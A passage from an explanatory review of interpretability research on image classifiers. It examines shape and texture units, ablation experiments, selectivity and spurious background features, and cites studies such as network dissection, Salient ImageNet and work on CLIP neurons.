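| ResNet-50, stage 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-50, stage 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| ResNet-50, stage 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| ResNet-50, stage 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |
| AlexNet, first convolutional layer | 17.0% | 35.0% | 16.6% | 35.3% |
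| AlexNet, last convolutional layer | 21.3% | 24.5% | 25.2% | 21.0% |
| AlexNet, fc7 | 18.0% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 21.5% |

Training on repainted photographs mainly changes the later layers. In the ordinary AlexNet, the share for shape falls between the last convolutional layer, where researchers usually look for object units, and fc7, just before the readout, while the share for texture rises. In the AlexNet trained on repainted photographs, the share for shape does not fall between these layers.

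The formula gives shape a positive share even if no unit encodes it, so the percentages don't mean that 17% of ResNet-50's last-stage units are shape units. The same estimate assigns 276 of 2,048 dimensions to shape in a bag-of-local-features network, which can't represent an outline because it uses 9-pixel patches. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets 349, and the 73 extra dimensions are better evidence of larger shapes than the full 349. Islam and colleagues say that the absolute numbers depend on the choice of baseline and formula, and that comparisons between networks are safer.

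The label "shape" is also imprecise, because both pictures in a shape pair come from the same photograph and so share a background layout as well as an object. A unit that responds to the horizon behind a cow, for example, would count towards shape.

The estimate is a poor measure of the shape or texture bias in a network's answers. Training ResNet-50 on repainted photographs nearly quadrupled its share of shape answers on cue-conflict images, but raised the estimated share of shape dimensions in its last stage by only about half. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) nevertheless uses the estimate from the final convolutional layer as the network's shape and texture bias.

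### Removing the shape units

Islam and colleagues also ranked ResNet-50's last-stage units by how specific they were to shape or texture, then set the top units to zero. They did not measure the effect on the network's class labels. Instead, they had trained small added networks to mark objects in ordinary photographs from the last-stage activations. One kind marked only where the object was, and the other also had to name its class at each pixel. The scores are mean IoUs:

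| Units removed | Location, ordinary | Location and class, ordinary | Location, repainted | Location and class, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 50.9% | 76.4% | 53.7% |
| Top 300 for shape | 61.6% | 38.0% | 58.6% | 25.8% |
| Top 300 for texture | 66.3% | 37.6% | 55.0% | 27.9% |
| Top 300 for anything else | 62.9% | 40.0% | 62.3% | 30.1% |

In the ordinary network, removing shape units and removing texture units harmed the added network's ability to name classes almost equally. Removing 300 of the remaining units did only about two points less damage. These results are weak evidence that the top shape units have a special role.

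Islam and colleagues conclude that the network trained on repainted photographs relies more on its shape units. The table only partly supports this, since removing that network's texture units lowered the location scores more than removing its shape units did. The scores before any units were removed also match those of an added network with one layer for the ordinary ResNet-50 and three layers for the network trained on repainted photographs, so the drops in their scores may not be comparable.

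A second experiment gives clearer support. The researchers kept only the top shape units or only the top texture units, and trained the added networks on those. The texture units gave better results for the ordinary ResNet-50, while the shape units gave better results for the version trained on repainted photographs.

Neither experiment shows whether a unit that dissection labels "dog" is among the shape units. Islam and colleagues compared their estimate with dissection only by the number of texture units, not unit by unit.

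### Dissected units and cue-conflict images

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, combined dissection with cue-conflict images. They labelled the units of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 by IoU, then ablated each unit in turn. A unit's Shape score is the number of images that the network classified by shape before the ablation and classified differently after it. Its Texture score is the same count for images originally classified by texture.

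Dissection labels one unit in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer "spiralled", with an IoU of 5.7%. The unit responds most strongly to circular patterns, including car wheels and clocks. Its Shape score is 18 and its Texture score is 22, so this "texture" unit also helps AlexNet recognise clocks by their shape. Dissection labels a unit in the fifth layer "cobwebbed", with an IoU of 5.4%. Its Shape score is 3 and its Texture score is 17, and Chen and colleagues found that it helps the network identify animals by their fur.

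The raw scores are hard to compare because AlexNet followed texture on 74% of the images that counted. Between 669 and 877 images counted for each network, so AlexNet gave roughly 180 to 230 shape answers and 490 to 650 texture answers. Ablating the "spiralled" unit changed about 8–10% of AlexNet's shape answers but only 3–5% of its texture answers. Ablating the "cobwebbed" unit changed 1–2% of the network's shape answers and about 3% of its texture answers.

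On average, the Texture scores of AlexNet's texture units were almost twice their Shape scores, which Chen and colleagues describe as a heavy texture bias. But AlexNet originally gave nearly three times as many texture answers as shape answers, so ablating these units changed a larger share of its shape answers. Those shape answers may have led the alternatives by smaller margins, in which case almost any ablation could have changed them.

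Burgert and colleagues object that the textures contain pieces of local shape, and the "spiralled" unit also shows why this matters for single units. One image whose label depended on this unit combines the shape of a clock with the texture of a bicycle. If the bicycle texture includes round wheels, the unit may have responded to the same curves in both the shape and the texture.

A more direct test of what makes a unit fire would record its activation map for the image of the cat with elephant skin. Bau and colleagues (2020) mention a supplementary analysis that used stylised images to compare units' sensitivity to texture and shape, but the main article doesn't report its results.

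### Fewer object units in networks that prefer shape

Chen and colleagues found fewer object units in adversarially trained networks, which learn from photographs with small changes computed to fool them, than in ordinary networks. The adversarially trained networks had fewer even though they relied more on shape. On cue-conflict images, they followed shape about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for the ordinary ones.

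With adversarial training, GoogLeNet had 20% fewer object units and 26% fewer part units than with standard training, but 34% more texture units and 102% more colour units. AlexNet had 28% fewer object units. It had 30 fewer units for dogs and 13 fewer for cats, but 40 more for sky.

A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs also had fewer object units than an ordinary one. When researchers trained it further on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it went back to classifying mainly by texture and gained object units.

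This suggests that many dog and cat units depend on fur and other fine detail, which becomes less useful under both kinds of training. But the evidence is indirect. The adversarially trained networks also classified ordinary photographs much less accurately (GoogLeNet's accuracy fell from 70% to 44%), so they may have lost dog units because they were worse at telling breeds apart.

### Face units before any training

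Some units are selective before a network has learned anything. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet's filters random weights and looked for units that responded to faces. They counted each position in a filter's activation map as a separate unit, which gives 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. On average, about 250 of these responded significantly more to faces than to other images. Chance alone would produce at most about 43 at the significance level they used.

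Baek and colleagues used grey images matched for brightness, contrast, and the size and position of the object. To test whether local features explained the response to faces, they altered the faces in two ways. One version had small patches in the wrong places. The other, called a texform, kept the statistics of the local texture but not the overall layout. The face-selective units responded more to intact faces than to either version, and no more to the altered faces than to other objects. Their response therefore depends on how the parts of the face are arranged.

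Selective positions also appeared for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For gazanias, a kind of flower, the scrambled and texform controls gave the same result as for faces. The classes with the most selective positions tended to have simple layouts, so a random filter may only need to match a coarse arrangement of light and dark areas.

Islam and colleagues estimate that an untrained ResNet-50 is mostly sensitive to texture, with 872 of its last-stage dimensions for texture and 268 for shape. The face result concerns only 0.6% of the positions in one layer of a different network, so it doesn't contradict this estimate.

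Selectivity for an object's layout is therefore not enough to show that a detector arose through training. That claim also needs a comparison between the trained network and an untrained one of the same design. Baek and colleagues' measure is weaker than IoU because it requires only a reliably stronger response to the object, not overlap with it. Their result therefore doesn't imply that 39 classes would meet network dissection's IoU threshold in an untrained network.

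Selectivity for faces also doesn't show that a network uses those responses to make decisions. The researchers had discarded AlexNet's classification layers, so the face responses could not affect any decision. The responses still contained usable information, because a separate classifier trained on 465 selective positions in one network detected faces nearly as well as one trained on all 43,264.

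This selectivity fell after later training on ImageNet, which includes photographs of faces but has no face class. It rose when the training set also included the researchers' own face images.

### Combinations of units

Shape and texture may be easier to separate in combinations of units than in single units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes a method that learns two sets of directions in a network's activations, one for content and one for style. The researchers used each set to search for the images most similar to each cue-conflict image. Searches with the content directions tended to return images from the shape's category, and searches with the style directions returned images from the texture's category.

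The separation was incomplete. Searches by texture were accurate with both sets, so the content directions still carried information about texture. A direction labelled "content" can therefore respond to a mixture of cues, as a unit labelled "cat" can.

Sparse autoencoders have not yet solved the problem of distinguishing responses to shape, texture and surroundings. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) interprets each direction by the photographs that activate it most. One direction responds mainly to several species of gull. Gulls resemble each other in outline and plumage, and photographs of them often include sea or sky, so these photographs can't show which of the three the direction responds to. No one appears to have published a test of single sparse-autoencoder directions on stylised images or silhouettes, although both have been available since 2018.

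## Do decisions depend on the object units?

Ablation tests whether a network's answers depend on a unit by setting that unit's output to zero. In 2018, two research groups used this test on image classifiers and reached different conclusions about selective units.

### Damage to overall accuracy

If a network's decisions depend mainly on selective units, removing them should harm its performance more than removing other units. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny photographs in ten classes, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They measured each unit's selectivity for the class that activated it most on average, using the ratio that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS. Then they ablated units and recorded how much the network's error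 increased over all the test images.

A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much its removal harmed the network. The rank correlation between the two was 0.095 in the digit network. It was −0.428 in the network for tiny photographs, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm there. Nearly all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In ResNet-50, too, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network.

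They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A snow unit in a scene classifier may fire for ski slopes, igloos and mountain paths. Its class selectivity would then be low, however well its activation map fits the snow.

### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy hides most of the damage from removing a unit. They removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Every class has the same number of test photographs, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers overall accuracy by 23 / 365, or 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.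 For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

With 365 classes and only 200 test photographs for each, the worst-hit class will look bad after almost any change, partly by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared removing a unit with removing a random direction, using the same kind of rotation as the earlier test of dissection. They rotated the layer's activations, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. In a layer of 256 units, this removes on average 1/256 of every unit's signal, instead of the whole signal of one unit. If information about beds were spread evenly over the layer, removing the bed unit would reduce accuracy on bedrooms no more than removing a random direction.

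In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing a unit reduced accuracy on the most affected class more than removing a random direction did. The difference in overall accuracy was tiny.

Zhou and colleagues then removed units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most lowered accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random units had almost no effect.

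They also tested whether a unit's match with concepts predicts which class loses the most accuracy when the unit is removed. They trained five AlexNets from different random starting weights and fitted a simple statistical model on three of them to predict this class from a unit's IoU with each of about 1,200 concepts. On the other two networks, the model picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of the units. Class selectivity did about as well, at 38.1%. The concept matches that dissection measures therefore help predict which class depends on a unit, although the predictions were wrong for most units.

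The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's class selectivity is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls when the unit is removed, but found that it predicts the drop in the worst-hit class fairly well.

### The ski-resort experiment

Bau and colleagues (2020) asked how many units a VGG-16 trained on scenes needs for one class. They removed each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer in turn and ranked them by how much the network's accuracy on ski resorts fell. They ranked the units using training photographs and ran the final tests on different ones, so a unit could not rank high through luck on the test photographs. They did not retrain the network after removing units.

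Dissection had matched the four most important units with snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed units in groups. They scored ski resorts against all other scenes by balanced accuracy:

| Units removed | Ski resorts (guessing: 50%) | All 365 classes (guessing: 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
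| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network's ability to recognise ski resorts therefore depends almost entirely on 20 of the 512 units. The other classes showed the same pattern. Averaged over all 365 classes, removing the 20 units most important to a class lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Balanced accuracy probably understates the damage. If the network rarely calls another scene a ski resort, its specificity is close to 100%, and the share of ski resorts it recognises is about twice the balanced accuracy, minus 100%. That share would fall from 63% to 28% without the first four units, and to 7% without all 20.

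All-class accuracy drops only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%, but more than half of that 0.7-point loss must come from classes other than ski resorts, perhaps other snowy or mountainous places. Even if the network missed every ski resort, all-class accuracy would fall by at most 100 / 365, or 0.27 points. The network therefore uses these units for other classes too. Bau and colleagues also found that units important to many classes tend to match their concepts better than units important to one class or none.

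A second experiment used adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to a photograph so that the network misclassifies it. After one attack, the network labelled a ski resort "bedroom". The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees had become less active, while units for beds, heads and sofas had become more active in places where the photograph showed none of them. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those that the ablation tests had shown to be important to the classes involved. This fits the ablation results, but an attack that changes the scores will tend to change the units that influence them most, whatever those units respond to.

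### Units chosen by effect

Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units because removing each one did damage, not because of their labels, so we should expect removing all of them to do some damage. It is more surprising that recognizing a class depends on so few units.

To test whether decisions depend on object units as such, an experimenter would have to choose the units by label. The experimenter could, for instance, remove every unit labelled "snow" and compare the damage with the effect of removing equally many units that are just as active but have unrelated labels. In the same article, Bau and colleagues chose units by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, the generated pictures contained 53.3% fewer tree pixels. But in a generator, the unit's activity comes before the picture, so this result can't show how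 a classifier uses a tree unit.

Whether a classifier is using the right evidence also depends on the task. Snow and trees are part of what makes a place a ski resort, so a scene classifier should rely on them. In an object classifier with a snowmobile class, the same snow unit would respond to the background. Its IoU could be just as high, and removing it could harm the classifier just as much, but the harm would show that the classifier relies on a shortcut.

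Zhou and colleagues removed a wheel unit from an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. As one would hope, this did the most damage to classes where wheels are an important part of the object. Removing another unit, which responded to trade signs on a white background, hurt the classes "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle". These objects often have lettering on a pale surface, but it isn't a defining feature of a tow truck.

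### Which cue does the network lose?

Ablation on ordinary photographs can't show which cue made the unit fire. Take the three imaginary units from the test of cat detectors, of which A responds to a cat's shape, B to fur and C to the sofa. Suppose each adds 5 to the score for "cat" when it is active:

| Unit removed | Cat on a sofa | Cat with elephant skin on a sofa | Cat on a beach |
|---|---|---|---|
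| None | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| A (shape) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B (fur) | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| C (sofa) | 10 | 5 | 10 |

If every cat in the test set sits on a sofa, all three units look equally important. Removing the units on the altered pictures as well would distinguish them. Similarly, snow in ordinary photographs is white, smooth and usually on a slope, so removing the snow unit lowers the score for ski resorts whichever of these properties it responds to.

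Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image generator to remove the labelled object from scene photographs, then measured how units in a ResNet-50 responded. One unit's activation fell to near zero when the volcano was removed, and another's did when the steam train was removed, so these units weren't responding to the rest of the scene alone. But removing the train removes both its outline and its metal surface, so the test can't show which of them the unit responds to. It also doesn't check whether the network's answer depends on the unit. Tracing a decision from cue to unit to answer would require both editing the photograph and ablating the unit.

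### Networks trained to be less selective

Setting a unit to zero also puts the rest of the network in a state it wasn't trained for. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this with experiments on zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region of the brain disrupts the bird's singing at once because it disturbs other circuits that depend on the region, but after permanent damage to the same region the song recovers. In language models, later components can instead partly make up for a missing one. The effect of an ablation therefore depends on both the unit and how the rest of the network responds.

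The effect of disabling units also depends on the value they are fixed at. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation harmed performance more than fixing them at zero. This may be because many units are inactive for most images, so zero is a normal value for them, while a constant small activation is not.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, add that if several units carry the same information, removing any one of them will do little damage and make the information seem unimportant. They also point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units in the first place. They therefore changed the training. A network normally learns by reducing its classification error, and they had it reduce this quantity instead:

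classification error − α · (mean class selectivity of the units)

A negative α penalizes selectivity, so the network learns to avoid it, while a positive α rewards selectivity.

Without the extra term, a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Accuracy dropped only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. In a smaller network for tiny photographs, Leavitt and Morcos reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by about 2%.

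Even small increases in selectivity lowered accuracy, and at α = 5 the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In an article on the work, Meta AI (2020) compared selective units to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but doesn't propel the car.

A network could satisfy the new training goal by spreading the same class information over combinations of units, as a rotation does. Leavitt and Morcos looked for the most selective combinations and found that these also became less selective as they increased the penalty, except in the last two convolutional layers, where researchers usually look for object units. In those layers, the most selective combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the penalty, so class information may have moved from single units to combinations of them.

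The experiment shows that a network can classify well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. The penalty also targets selectivity for classes, so a network trained with it could still contain a snow unit that fires for many kinds of scene.

Zhou and colleagues had already found that training affects how much a network depends on single units. They trained an AlexNet with dropout, switching off a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each step. Afterwards, removing any one unit from that layer did much less damage to the worst-hit class, and they found far fewer interpretable units there using dissection. Overall accuracy was 2% lower. Single units one layer earlier became more important, which suggests that the specialisation had partly moved there.

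### Removing units in groups

Selectivity may have predicted damage poorly in 2018 because it ignores how active a unit is. A unit with a perfect selectivity score may still respond so weakly that it passes very little to the next layer. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups for each class, based on both selectivity (how much more active a unit was for that class than for others) and overall activity. They then removed one group at a time and recorded how many places the correct label fell in the network's ranking of all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

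In AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101, removing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of the label "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. For the junco, a small bird, no group in any layer caused a fall of more than 60 places. AlexNet and VGG-16 showed the pattern most clearly, while several other groups also mattered in MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. Part of the effect is expected, because setting a very active unit to zero changes the next layer's input more than doing the same to a less active one.

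Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each group's activations to measure how much information the group contained about the class. Units that were much less active for the class than for others were very informative, because their low activity helped identify the class. But removing them did not make the network worse at recognising the class, so it apparently did not need that information.

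### The "fishing" units

A ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images in ten classes such as forest, river and highway, shows a striking mismatch between its units' labels and their use. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) labelled the units automatically, using one model to caption the images that activated each unit most and a language model to summarise what the captions had in common. The images were drawn from a collection that included ImageNet and Broden as well as the satellite images. In the last stage of the network, 41.65% of the units had labels related to fishing, and another 29.74% had labels related to pink or purple.

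The researchers removed each set of units and tested the network on satellite images. These are the results for three of the ten classes:

| Units removed | Forest | Highway | River | Average of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.00% | 96.00% | 92.80% | 95.26% |
| "Fishing" | 98.00% | 96.00% | 92.80% | 95.26% |
| "Pink" and "purple" | 0.00% | 62.00% | 76.00% | 24.33% |

Removing the fishing units left every class's accuracy unchanged to two decimal places, so Bai and colleagues conclude that these units are irrelevant to the task. They describe the pink and purple units as spuriously correlated with six classes, including forest and pasture, because without those units the network no longer recognised any image of these classes.

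The fishing result is surprising because removing 853 working units, or 41.65% of the stage's 2,048, should change at least a few close decisions, even if fishing has nothing to do with land use. The simplest explanation is that these units never fired on satellite images, but Bai and colleagues don't report whether they did.

The units may have fired only on ordinary photographs of fishing, but it would be odd for so many units in a satellite classifier to do so. They may also have been dead, meaning they output zero for every image. All images tie for a dead unit, so a program that looks for its top images may return the first files in the collection. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish often photographed in an angler's hands, so hundreds of dead units could have received the same label this way. Recording the units' activations on the satellite images would show whether they ever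 took part in a decision.

If the fishing units were inactive, the result for the pink and purple units is also less impressive. Those 609 units would make up about half of the 1,195 that remain, and losing half of its working units could badly impair a network whatever they respond to. To show that these particular units matter, one would have to remove 609 other active units and find that this does less harm. Even if they do matter, colour may be a useful cue for telling a forest from a lake.

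A second network in the same paper shows that units without a clear label can matter too. It turns aerial photographs of farmland into lists of numbers, from which a separate classifier predicts the crop or land cover. Bai and colleagues treated a unit as uninterpretable if its label resembled no other unit's label. With the classifier unchanged, removing these units, about half of the fourth layer, lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 56.0%, and removing a similar number of random units lowered it to 49.5%. A retrained classifier could do without the uninterpretable units, reaching 72.0% accuracy after the researchers removed 59% of the layer.

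### Experiments from 2026

Some recent studies choose units by what they respond to, which avoids the main weakness of the ski-resort experiment. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) describes a model in which units with similar responses form regions, as they do in the brain. Suppressing the 10% most face-selective units in its image network impaired face recognition. Artificially activating face-selective units made the model more likely to report a face, whatever the image showed.

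*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) projects each unit's activity back onto a photograph of a Birman cat and ranks the units by how much of the result falls on the cat's tail. When the 70% of units most concentrated on the tail were removed, the probability of the correct class was 0.61, compared with 0.83 when a random 70% were removed and 0.88 when the least concentrated 70% were removed. The ranking came from one photograph but also worked for others of the same class. The tail units evidently matter, but the network had plenty of other evidence for the cat, since it still gave the correct class a probability of 0.61 without them.

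*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used a retrieval system to pick the filters associated with each of ten classes. Removing these filters lowered accuracy from 100% to 61.7%, while removing random filters lowered it by only 3.6 points. Amplifying eight filters associated with a wrong class switched the network's answer to that class in 76.3% of trials, compared with 6.7% for random filters. Because the amplification was very strong, this test shows that the filters can control the answer, but the removal test is better evidence that they do so on normal images.

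Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, replace a unit's activation with its contribution to the score. In the simplest version, this is

contribution = activation × (change in the score per unit of activation)

If a unit's activation is 5 and each increase of 1 in activation lowers an answer's score by 2, the unit's contribution to that score is −10. An activation map would show that the unit is strongly active, but not that it lowers the score. In ResNet-50, far more units were active than made a large contribution to a given answer.

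Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions to find groups of units that act together. For the class "black widow", a spider, removing the top 2% of units in a layer greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, they could disable a class by removing fewer units when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. As in the ski-resort experiment, they chose the units by their effect, so the black widow units could be responding to the spider's body or to its web.

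## Can an interpretable unit carry the background shortcut?

A unit can fit its label well and still be a shortcut for a class it supports. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a unit that probably responds to mountains. It is among the units that add most to the scores for mountains, valleys and volcanoes, and also for Alpine ibexes, marmots and skis, which people often photograph near mountains.

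A mountain is a core feature of a volcano because it is always part of the labelled object, but it is a spurious feature of an ibex because it only tends to occur with the animal. Similarly, snow is part of a ski resort but only the background of a snowmobile. Researchers therefore have to check each unit in relation to a specific class.

### Sorting units into core and spurious

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, devised a way to do this with little human labour. They used an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because earlier work suggested that people can interpret the units of such networks more easily. The layer before its readout has 2,048 units, too many for people to inspect for every class. Singla and Feizi therefore ranked the units for each class by

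importance(k,c) = m(k,c) · w(k,c)

where m(k,c) is unit k's mean activation on the training photographs that the network assigns to class c, and w(k,c) is the unit's readout weight for that class. A unit with a mean activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 adds an average of 1 to the class's score. The formula ignores the other classes, however. If the unit also adds 1 to every other score, it never changes an answer, but its importance is the same.

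They applied the formula to 232 classes, chosen mainly because classifiers did especially well or especially badly on them, and kept the five most important units for each. Five crowd workers then judged each pair of class and unit. The workers saw the five photographs that activated the unit most among those the network had assigned to the class, with heatmaps of the unit's activity. They also saw copies of the photographs altered to activate the unit more strongly, which helped when the heatmaps were ambiguous. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, but the altered copy showed that the unit responded to the wires.

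The workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the pair counted as spurious. Of the 1,160 pairs, 160 were spurious, and these came from 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were spurious. When Singla and colleagues extended the study to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs spurious, in 357 classes.

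About seven in eight of these pairs were core. A core unit can still respond to texture rather than shape, since a unit for fur is core for "dog". The count covers only five units per class, and spurious units were more common in fourth and fifth place than higher up, so there are probably more further down the ranking. The method can only find cues that have a location in the image. Singla and Feizi note that it could miss a cue such as a person's gender, which heatmaps may not reveal.

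### Noise on the water

Singla and Feizi used the units' activation maps as masks to test whether ordinary networks depend on the same features. For each pair of a class and a unit, they took the 65 training photographs of the class that activated the unit most. A second group of workers compared the photographs with the highest and lowest activation in each set. For 152 of the 160 spurious pairs, most workers agreed that the maps highlighted the same feature in both groups of photographs.

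The researchers then added noise where the mask was active:

x′ = x + σ · m · z

Here x is a pixel's value, m is the mask's value at that pixel (between 0 and 1), z is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and σ sets the strength of the noise. They chose noise over black patches because the networks had not been trained on images with blacked-out regions. At σ = 0.25, the picture is still easy to recognise. The ImageNet-9 tests replace the whole background at once, whereas these masks let an experimenter disturb one feature at a time.

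An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

So the network's answer depends heavily on what is around the duck. The network may still use the head, because the rest of the bird could be enough when the head is noisy. Noise could also make the water look like something else, such as gravel, rather than just hiding it. In 34 of the 93 classes, corrupting some spurious region caused a drop at least 20 points larger than corrupting some core region did. This criterion is lenient because it compares the most damaging spurious region with the least damaging core region.

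The drake result shows that the ordinary ResNet-50 depends on regions that activate a water unit in the adversarially trained network. Because the masks came from the adversarially trained network, the result doesn't show that the ordinary one has a water unit of its own.

Singla and Feizi also combined the masks for each photograph and tested four ordinary networks on all the classes. Noise on the spurious regions and noise on the core regions lowered accuracy by similar amounts, so they concluded that the networks don't distinguish between the two kinds of region. The 2022 study found fault with this comparison because it tested the two kinds of noise on different photographs, the masks for spurious features were less reliable, and the two kinds of mask could overlap, so "spurious" noise sometimes covered the object.

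Singla and colleagues therefore used the same photographs for both tests. They enlarged the core mask slightly and treated everything outside it as non-core. If a is a network's accuracy with noise outside the core region, b its accuracy with noise on the core region, and q the average of a and b, then

relative core sensitivity = (a − b) / (2 · min(q, 1 − q))

The denominator is the largest gap possible for a given q, so the measure doesn't favour networks just for tolerating noise in general. For a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way, a was 52.0% and b was 12.1%, which gives about 0.62. Noise on the object did far more damage than noise around it. Across 42 existing networks, the average was 0.41 for convolutional networks and 0.23 for transformers. With better-matched tests, then, networks depend more on core regions than on the rest of the image, although the rest clearly matters.

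The drake figures have some of the same faults, because Singla and Feizi tested each region on a different set of photographs. But that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.6 and 41.5 points.

Adversarial training lowered ResNets' average score on the new measure from 0.44 to 0.38, so adversarially trained networks seem to depend somewhat more on regions outside the object. An ordinary ResNet-50 might therefore have fewer spurious units among its top five than the network originally chosen.

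### Predicting mistakes from a unit's label

If a unit's label correctly names a shortcut, it should help people predict which change to a picture will mislead the network. Mu and Andreas tested this on a ResNet-18 scene classifier whose units they had labelled with combinations of concepts. They looked for units that had a large readout weight for a class and a label that included something unrelated to that class. One of the main units for "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room".

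The igloo did not have this effect across the other networks Mu and Andreas tried (AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161), all trained on the same scenes. But another example carried over better. A unit that responded to water that isn't blue contributed strongly to "swimming hole", and recolouring the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Mu and Andreas suggest that these networks learned the same bias from the training photographs, while the igloo mistake is peculiar to one network. If so, a spurious cue may work just by activating the same unit as the class, even if it doesn't often appear with the class.

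These are selected examples, and Mu and Andreas give no overall success rate. The igloo failed when it was too small, and a similar attempt to turn a street into a "fire escape" was less reliable.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured how often such predictions succeed. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name that fits it best. Ablating one unit reveals little because others can compensate, so Gandelsman and colleagues instead calculated what each unit adds to the output through the later attention layers, which combine information from different image patches. Each unit's effect was significant in less than 2% of images. The effect also pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so they could describe it as a weighted sum of words. One unit's description included both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

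They then used the descriptions to find things that would make CLIP mistake one class for another, such as a dog for a deer. They selected the 100 units that mattered most for telling the two classes apart and gave every word j in a list of 30,000 the score

s(j) = g(j,1) · p(1) + g(j,2) · p(2) + … + g(j,100) · p(100)

where g(j,k) is the weight of the word in unit k's description and p(k) is how strongly that unit's direction points towards the wrong class. A language model wrote scenes that combined the true class with some of the 25 highest-scoring words, and an image generator turned the scenes into pictures. The researchers removed pictures that lacked the true object or contained the wrong one. These are the average numbers of pictures, out of 100, that CLIP misclassified when choosing between the two classes:

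| Object in the picture | Wrong answer | Words from the selected units | Words from random units | Words closest in meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird | frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship | automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship | truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse | automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The selected units predicted CLIP's mistakes better than random ones, so their descriptions contain information about those mistakes. Their advantage over the words closest in meaning is unclear for birds and frogs, where the results varied a lot between runs. Even for dogs, CLIP classified more than three quarters of the pictures correctly. Many of the cues that misled it were probably more like the igloo than the mountain behind an ibex, because the method relies on units that respond to several unrelated concepts.

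### Turning a spurious unit up and down

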